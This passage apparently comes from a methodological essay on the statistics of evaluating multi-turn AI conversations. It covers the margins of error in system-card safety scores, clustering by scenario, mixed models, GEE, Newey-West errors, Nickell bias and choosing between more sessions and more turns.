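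Fifty conversations are enough to distinguish a good system prompt from none, but too few to rank similar models. The five Claude models in the card score between 54% and 69% on suicide and self-harm through the API. Even the largest gap, 15 points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, is smaller than its margin of error of about ±17 points. Anthropic sensibly calls Fable 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 overall, although Fable 5.1 scores 6 points higher.

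Opus 5's margin is narrower, at ±9, which is consistent with a sample of 100 conversations. One likely reason is that Anthropic pools runs with and without extended reasoning when a model offers both. If both sets of runs used the same 50 scenarios, the 100 conversations are clustered by scenario and the true margin is wider.

A new test in the same card, on influence operations, uses 16 scenarios and generates 10 conversations from each. If conversations from the same scenario have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 160 conversations give about as much information as 43 independent ones.

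The perfect scores are reported without a margin of error. The child safety results are consistent with a test of about 150 conversations, and 150 successes out of 150 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.4%. That is a good result, but readers who see only "100%" may think it is more certain than it is.

Scores from different system cards may not be comparable. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm. The September 2026 card reports 69% for the newer Opus 5. Anthropic updates its evaluations between cards, so the lower score doesn't establish that the newer model is worse. Running the older model on the current test would settle the question.

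### One hundred conversations or one thousand replies

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects its users. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn evaluations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. Anthropic's own suicide and self-harm test appears to have 50 conversations, half the suggested minimum for complex multi-turn evaluations.

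Suppose the model fails 2% of the items in each kind of test. Wilson's method gives these 95% intervals:

| | Failures | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 single replies | 20 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 1.8 points |

The multi-turn test can't distinguish a model that fails one conversation in 170 from one that fails one in 14. If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6% with 100 conversations, but only about 0.4% with 1,000 replies.

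Single-turn tests can give a narrower confidence interval than tests of whole conversations, but they measure a different quantity and can miss failures that occur late in a conversation. Suppose a model never fails in the first 20 turns and then has a 0.5% risk of failure at every turn. Neither 1,000 single-turn tests nor 100 ten-turn conversations will find a failure. But about 14% of 50-turn conversations will fail, so a test with 100 of them will almost certainly find the problem. A multi-turn score therefore needs a stated conversation length, and some test conversations should be as long as the longest that users commonly have.

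Long conversations are also useful when the risk of failure is the same for every reply. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, 1,000 single replies have a 63% chance of including at least one failure, while 100 conversations of 50 turns have a 99% chance. The conversations cost more to run because they contain five times as many replies. As the first table shows, this advantage disappears if the failures are concentrated in very few sessions, and then only testing more conversations will help.

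Anthropic recommends using distinct scenarios, and this matters as much as how many there are. It also recommends running each one several times and averaging the scores, but extra runs can't make up for having too few scenarios, just as repeating benchmark questions can't make up for having too few questions.

Another recommendation is to include cases of different severity and report the results for each level. Separate results can show failures in the most dangerous cases that an average would hide, but they divide an already small sample. If 100 conversations cover four levels equally, each level has 25, and finding no failures at one level is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. An evaluator who mainly cares about severe cases should therefore give them more than an equal share of the conversations.

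Anthropic lists the use of only single-turn conversations as a common fault of wellbeing evaluations. It also advises against measuring a consumer chatbot's risks through the API. The 34-point difference between Fable 5.1's two scores on suicide and self-harm is a good reason to follow that advice.

The guidance calls for measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful replies, and the refusal rate also depends on whether evaluators count single turns or whole sessions. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless single-turn questions about suicide and self-harm. A worried parent or a student nurse might ask 20 such questions in a session. If refusals were independent, the chance of at least one would be 8.6%. It could be lower if refusals cluster, or higher if earlier questions make the model more likely to refuse later ones. Anthropic measures these refusals only in single turns,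 so its results don't show whether either happens.

### Risk across several conversations

A single conversation can also be too small a unit. OpenAI notes that someone may show signs of distress in one conversation and make a related request in another, where it looks harmless. ChatGPT can now use short notes about earlier conversations, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI again doesn't give the starting rates.

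When such notes are in use, a new conversation no longer starts with a fresh context, and two conversations with the same user can influence each other. An evaluator then has to simulate people who return several times, and count each person as one observation. The failure rate per person has the same ambiguity as the rate per conversation. If 1% of conversations fail and each person has 20 of them, the share of people affected is 18% if failures are independent, but 1% if every affected person has failures in all 20 conversations.

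An early mistake can also affect later sessions through the notes. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An inaccurate note could make the model too cautious, or not cautious enough, in every conversation that uses it. An evaluator could measure this effect by editing the note and rerunning the later conversations, much as researchers edit an early reply within a session.

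## Choosing a design and an analysis for session data

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two customer service models is better. The evaluator writes 60 scenarios, such as a customer whose parcel arrived broken, and a simulated user plays each scenario three times with each model. Every session has 20 turns, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100. That makes 360 sessions and 7,200 scores. Model A averages 72 and model B averages 69.

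How much the 3-point lead is worth depends on where the variation in scores comes from. Say that a single score has a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points), made up as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some scenarios are harder for both models | 60 |
| Some scenarios are harder for one model in particular | 20 |
| Sessions with the same scenario and model differ | 40 |
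| Turns within a session differ | 280 |

Two turns in the same session share the first three sources of variance, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 120/400 = 0.3. The variation between turns also has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3.

A real evaluator wouldn't know these figures, but fixing them lets us calculate how each analysis would perform. The true standard error of the difference between the models is 1.18 points. The last column shows how often each analysis would find a significant difference at the 5% level if the models were equally good:

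| Analysis | Standard error it reports | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn independent | 0.47 | 43% |
| Newey-West with four lags | 0.74 | 22% |
| Mixed model that assumes the same gap between models in every scenario | 0.92 | 12% |
| Every session independent | 1.27 | 3% |
| One paired difference per scenario | 1.18 | 5% |

### One number per session

The analysis in the last row is the simplest. The evaluator averages the 20 scores of each session, averages the three sessions for each scenario and model, and subtracts model B's result from model A's. This leaves 60 differences, one per scenario.

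The turns contribute about 25 to the variance of a session's average. (Without autocorrelation it would be 280/20 = 14.) The variance of one scenario's difference is therefore

2 × (20 + 40/3 + 25/3) ≈ 83

Dividing by 60 and taking the square root gives 1.18. The 95% interval for model A's lead runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points.

Pairing removes the 60 in the first table from this calculation. If each model had its own 60 scenarios, the standard error would be 1.84 and the interval would include zero. Miller also gives a clustered formula for paired scores, which produces practically the same result from the 7,200 individual scores.

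Treating every session as independent looks almost as good in the table only because two mistakes nearly cancel. Ignoring the pairing makes the standard error too large, and ignoring that three sessions share a scenario makes it too small. If the variances of 60 and 20 were swapped, this analysis would still give a standard error of 1.27, but the true standard error would be 1.65.

The paired comparison assumes that the scenarios are independent and that the average of 60 differences roughly follows a bell curve. It needs no assumption about how turns depend on each other. However, averaging a session's scores hides when things went wrong. An evaluator can instead summarise each session by, for example, the last five scores minus the first five, or whether any score was below 20, and analyse that summary in the same way.

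### Mixed models

A mixed model uses all 7,200 scores at once and describes each as a sum:

score = model's average + scenario + scenario × model + session + turn

The first term is fixed and the others are random, meaning the method treats these 60 scenarios as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much such scenarios vary. It does the same for sessions.

Psychologists debated which terms should be random long before language models existed. Experiments on language often gave many people the same short list of words, and the analysis treated only the people as a sample. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) argued that words also vary, so a difference found between nouns and verbs might hold only for the words on the list. In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests that treat only the people or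 only the words as a sample can, in extreme cases, give false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Scenarios correspond to the words here. A random intercept accounts for each scenario's overall difficulty, but the analysis also needs a random slope, the scenario × model term, which lets the gap between the models vary across scenarios. Without the random slope, the analysis treats three sessions of one scenario as if they were evidence from three scenarios, and the standard error shrinks to 0.92.

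Leaving out random slopes can do much more damage than it did in our data. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, simulated 24 people responding to 12 or 24 items, with every item appearing in both conditions. Models with only random intercepts gave false positives 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for models with random slopes. In these simulations, the effect of condition varied across both people and items, by about as much as the residual noise.

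Under Barr and colleagues' rule, a unit needs a random intercept if it supplies more than one observation, and a random slope for any effect where it supplies more than one observation under each condition. Our scenarios need both. Sessions need only an intercept, because no session uses both models.

*How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* says, citing *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015), that including every possible slope can reduce power considerably when some of the variances are tiny. The software may also fail to find a solution. Barr and colleagues, however, found little loss of power in their simulations. This disagreement matters less for our data, since the comparison needs only one slope and 60 scenarios are enough to estimate it. If the software still fails, Barr and colleagues' results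 suggest dropping the correlation between intercepts and slopes but keeping the slopes.

The evaluator can also model lag-1 autocorrelation in the turn errors. With 20 turns per session, however, strong autocorrelation is hard to distinguish from lasting differences between sessions. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, about 55% of the variance between turns would appear as variance between session averages, even if the sessions had no lasting differences. This hardly affects the comparison of the models, because both kinds of variation make session averages less certain, but it matters when deciding whether the next evaluation should have more sessions or longer ones.

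On these balanced data, the full mixed model gives essentially the same answer as the 60 paired differences. It becomes more useful when sessions have different lengths, or when we test whether model A gets worse over a session faster than model B. That test needs another random slope, for how fast each session declines. Under Barr and colleagues' guideline, a unit needs no random slope for an interaction if one of the interacting factors doesn't vary within the unit. The language model doesn't vary within a session, so by this guideline sessions would need no slope for the interaction. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, calls the guideline technically correct but inadequate. If sessions decline at different rates for reasons specific to each session, an analysis without a random slope for turn number will treat 20 turns of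 one declining session as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the language model.

### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations, or GEE, estimate averages without modelling the sources of variation. The evaluator specifies how the average score depends on the model and guesses how scores in a cluster are correlated. The method uses the guess to weight the scores, then calculates clustered standard errors from the data. With enough clusters, a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but leaves the margin of error valid.

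The clusters have to be the 60 scenarios. If the evaluator clusters by session, GEE reports about 1.27, as in the table.

For average scores, GEE and the mixed model estimate the same 3 points. For pass-or-fail scores they can differ, because they answer different questions. Suppose half the scenarios are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 90% | 50% | 70% |
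| Model B passes | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Odds for A divided by odds for B | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

A mixed model on the usual log-odds scale estimates the odds ratio of 3, which compares model A's odds of passing with the other model's in a given scenario. GEE estimates the odds ratio of 2.33, which compares the two models' overall pass rates. Both are correct, but an operator who wants to know how many more customers model A would satisfy needs the overall rates.

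GEE can give biased estimates when a predictor depends on earlier replies. For example, if users write longer messages after a bad reply and the analysis includes message length, assuming that scores are correlated can cause bias because it brings in scores from other turns. Assuming zero correlation is safer. If annoyed users end sessions early, basic GEE describes only the turns that remain. A mixed model can correct for this if leaving depends on the scores already recorded, but not if it depends on something unrecorded.

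### Newey-West standard errors

Economists developed Newey-West standard errors for series such as monthly inflation. If γ₀ is the variance of the series and γ_l is the covariance between values l steps apart, the variance of the mean of n values is approximately

(1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − l/(L + 1)) γ_l]

where the sum runs from lag 1 to a chosen maximum L. The weights shrink with distance, and the formula ignores everything beyond L. It doesn't require geometric decay, but it does require the dependence to fade.

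In our data, even two turns at opposite ends of a session still have a covariance of 120, because they share a session and a scenario. With L = 4, the method leaves out most of this covariance and gives a standard error of 0.74. Using all 19 lags with equal weights would make it equivalent to clustering by session, which still doesn't account for scenarios shared between sessions.

Newey-West standard errors suit one long series, such as the log of a single agent that has run for 7,200 turns. They measure how precisely the log estimates that agent's long-run average, provided the agent's behaviour has no trend.

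### Using the previous score as a predictor

An evaluator interested in path dependence may want to predict each score from the one before:

score at turn t = session's level + φ × score at turn t − 1 + error

The true φ in our data is 0.3. If the evaluator ignores the session levels and pools all turns, the estimate is 0.51, because it also includes clustering. If the evaluator first subtracts each session's average to correct for this, the estimate is 0.23, which is too low.

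The second error is Nickell's bias, named after the economist Stephen Nickell. A session's average contains the luck of every turn in it. If turn 8 goes unusually well, it raises the average, which makes turn 7 look slightly worse by comparison. High scores therefore seem to follow low ones a little more often than they really do. When T turns have a predecessor, the bias is roughly

−(1 + φ)/(T − 1)

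or −0.07 for our sessions, where T is 19. In five-turn sessions, the exact formula gives a bias of −0.34, so a true φ of 0.3 would appear as about −0.04 and the persistence would vanish. Collecting more sessions doesn't help, since each one has the same bias. The underestimates of autocorrelation in Schessl's simulations and in Bertrand and colleagues' wage data come from the same problem of short series.

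Longer sessions reduce the bias. The evaluator can also correct for it using separate estimates of φ from the first and last ten turns of every session. These estimates have about twice the bias of the full estimate and average 0.15. Doubling the full estimate of 0.23 and subtracting this average gives 2 × 0.23 − 0.15 = 0.31, close to the true value. Making the session level a random term does not solve the problem by itself, because a standard mixed model assumes that predictors are unrelated to random terms, and the previous score is a predictor that contains the session level.

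The comparison of the two models should leave out the previous score. Including it would reduce the estimated lead from 3 points to 3 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.1, even with the correct φ, because the rest of the lead comes through the previous score. Subtracting each session's average would remove the difference between the models completely, because each session used only one model. Even a correct φ can't replace editing a reply and rerunning the session.

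### Few clusters or very unequal ones

Clustered standard errors estimate the variance from how much the clusters differ, so they need enough clusters to measure it. With 60 scenarios of equal size, even the simplest formula and the usual multiplier of 1.96 give false positives less than 6% of the time, but with five scenarios the rate is 15%, even if their differences are exactly normally distributed. In this ideal case, the evaluator can fix the problem by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G(G − 1) instead of G², where G is the number of clusters, and taking the multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, as with the five runs in Vending-Bench.

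Unequal clusters are harder to deal with. *Cluster-Robust Inference* argues that no fixed number of clusters, such as 50, is always enough. Clustered tests can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 dissimilar ones. With 201 clusters, one of which contains half the data, the false positive rate approaches 50%. Economists face this imbalance when they study American company law, because about half of all incorporations are in Delaware. Schessl's data are even more unbalanced, since one user supplied 79.1% of the turns.

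A treatment that reaches only a few clusters causes a similar problem. If only one scenario uses a new system prompt, the analysis fits that scenario's result exactly, with no error left over. The standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five, and adding more scenarios with the old prompt doesn't help.

Small-sample corrections compensate for the way an estimate follows its largest clusters. One of the most reliable is the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and recalculates the difference between the models. If d is the difference from all the data and d₍g₎ the difference without cluster g, the variance is

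(G − 1)/G × Σ (d₍g₎ − d)²

For 60 equal scenarios, this gives exactly the standard error of the paired comparison. For unequal scenarios, the estimate is usually larger than the standard formula's and less likely to understate the uncertainty. The 60 recalculated differences also show whether the result depends on a single scenario.

The wild bootstrap corrects the threshold for significance instead. For our 60 paired differences it works like this:

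1. Assume that the models are equally good, so that each scenario's difference is pure chance.
2. Flip a coin for each scenario and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads.
3. Calculate the average difference and its clustered standard error, and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these ratios that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

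This bootstrap keeps every scenario at its original size, whereas the ordinary bootstrap repeats some scenarios and omits others. It works well because the artificial datasets have the same large clusters as the real one. If the standard error is too small in the real data, it tends to be too small in the artificial data, so the real ratio must exceed a higher threshold.

Five clusters are still too few when coin flips set the signs. There are only 32 possible sign patterns, and each has a mirror image that gives a ratio of the same size, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. Multipliers with six possible values instead of two avoid this limit. *Cluster-Robust Inference* uses them for nine regions but still describes the results as doubtful because there are so few regions. No correction can replace data from additional scenarios.

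### More sessions or more turns

Before collecting any data, the evaluator has to divide a budget between sessions and turns. Suppose each session uses a new scenario. With k sessions of m turns, and leaving autocorrelation aside, the variance of a model's average score is

between-session variance/k + within-session variance/(km)

If starting a session costs c_s and each turn costs c_t, a budget B pays for k = B/(c_s + m × c_t) sessions. Substituting this for k gives a variance proportional to

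(c_s + m × c_t) × (between + within/m)

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m. One, m × c_t × between, grows with longer sessions, and the other, c_s × within/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √[(c_s/c_t) × (1 − ICC)/ICC]

If starting a session costs as much as ten turns and the ICC is 0.3, the best length is √(10 × 0.7/0.3), or about 5 turns. In our example, 180 sessions per model at 30 units each cost 5,400 units. The same money could buy:

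| Turns per session | Sessions | Standard error of a model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 360 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 270 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.86 |

Any length from 3 to 8 turns keeps the variance within 6% of the minimum, so the evaluator doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly. An autocorrelation of 0.3 moves the best length only slightly, to between 5 and 6 turns. The best length for a paired comparison is somewhat longer, about 7 turns here, because pairing removes part of the variation between sessions and so lowers the relevant ICC.

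The same reasoning applies to the number of sessions per scenario. Three sessions per scenario and model is the best choice for our comparison if writing a scenario costs about 2.8 times as much as running one session with each model. If scenarios are cheaper than that, it is better to write more of them and run fewer sessions on each. With 180 scenarios and one session per scenario and model, the standard error would be 0.97 instead of 1.18.

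The formula assumes that every turn costs the same, but later turns cost more because the context grows and the model has to process more text each time. If each turn costs 0.1 units more than the one before, the best session length falls only from 5 turns to 4, but 20-turn sessions give 2.4 times the variance of the best design for the same money, up from 1.5 times. Costs rise more slowly when the provider discounts text it has already processed.

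Second, it assumes that every turn measures the same thing. Five-turn sessions can't show how a model behaves at turn 40, however many of them the evaluator runs. To measure behavior at turn 40, the evaluator needs sessions of at least 40 turns, and each contributes only one score from that turn. With our 60 scenarios and three sessions, the margin of error for the difference at any single turn is about ±4.1 points, compared with ±2.4 for the average of 20 turns. If grading is the main expense, the evaluator can run all 40 turns and grade only a few chosen in advance.

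### Levels above the session

Separate sessions can still share a scenario, a user or a judge. *Cluster-Robust Inference* shows how much such grouping can matter, using a survey of 1.5 million American teenagers. Without clustering, the link between the minimum wage and teenage employment has a p-value below one in a million. Clustering by state and year raises it to 0.008, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Clustering by state raises it above that threshold, to 0.18, because data from the same state are similar from year to year, as in Bertrand and colleagues' wage data.

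The evaluator should cluster sessions by the highest level they share at which either the conclusion is meant to apply to other groups of the same kind or the evaluation assigned the model or prompt. If no level above the scenario meets either condition, clustering by scenario is enough, and clustering at a higher level only reduces precision. If two levels that meet a condition cross, as when several judges each score every scenario, the evaluator needs two-way clustering. This adds the variance clustered by scenario to the variance clustered by judge, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of scenario and judge, which would otherwise be counted twice.

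Our evaluator wants to know about customer requests in general, so the results need to generalize beyond the scenarios tested. They probably need to generalize beyond the simulated users too, because the models will serve real customers, not one particular language model playing them. Suppose the evaluator uses four simulated users for 15 scenarios each, and each user shifts the gap between the models by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points. This adds 9/4 to the variance of the difference and raises the standard error from 1.18 to 1.91. With only four clusters, the margin of error becomes about ±6 points, and model A's lead is no longer significant. With the same four users, another thousand scenarios wouldn't bring the standard error below 1.5.

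With a single simulated user, as in the original design, the problem is at least as large, but no analysis can measure it because estimating how much simulated users differ requires more than one. The evaluator can either add more simulated users or state that the result holds only for the one used. The same applies to a single judge model. Pairing cancels the effect of a judge's general strictness but not of a preference for one model's style. The judge should also score each session in a fresh context.

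Logs of real conversations usually contain repeat users. In Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that Schessl analysed, 303 of the 439 speakers took part in more than one call. Schessl also resampled the main corpus by user. Of the 35 associations that had passed when conversations were the unit, 15 now failed, while six that had not passed before now did. This check is rough because the corpus has only four users. A better corpus would have many more people and fewer conversations per person.

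If an agent keeps memory between sessions, the analysis has to use a unit larger than the session. When the agent keeps notes about each customer, sessions are clustered by customer, as with ChatGPT's safety summaries. When it keeps one shared memory for all customers, the whole deployment is a single observation. The evaluator can clear the memory before every session to get 360 separate sessions again, but this tests a product without memory. To test the product as customers will use it, the evaluator has to start several copies with empty memories, run a full series of sessions on each, and compare the copies.
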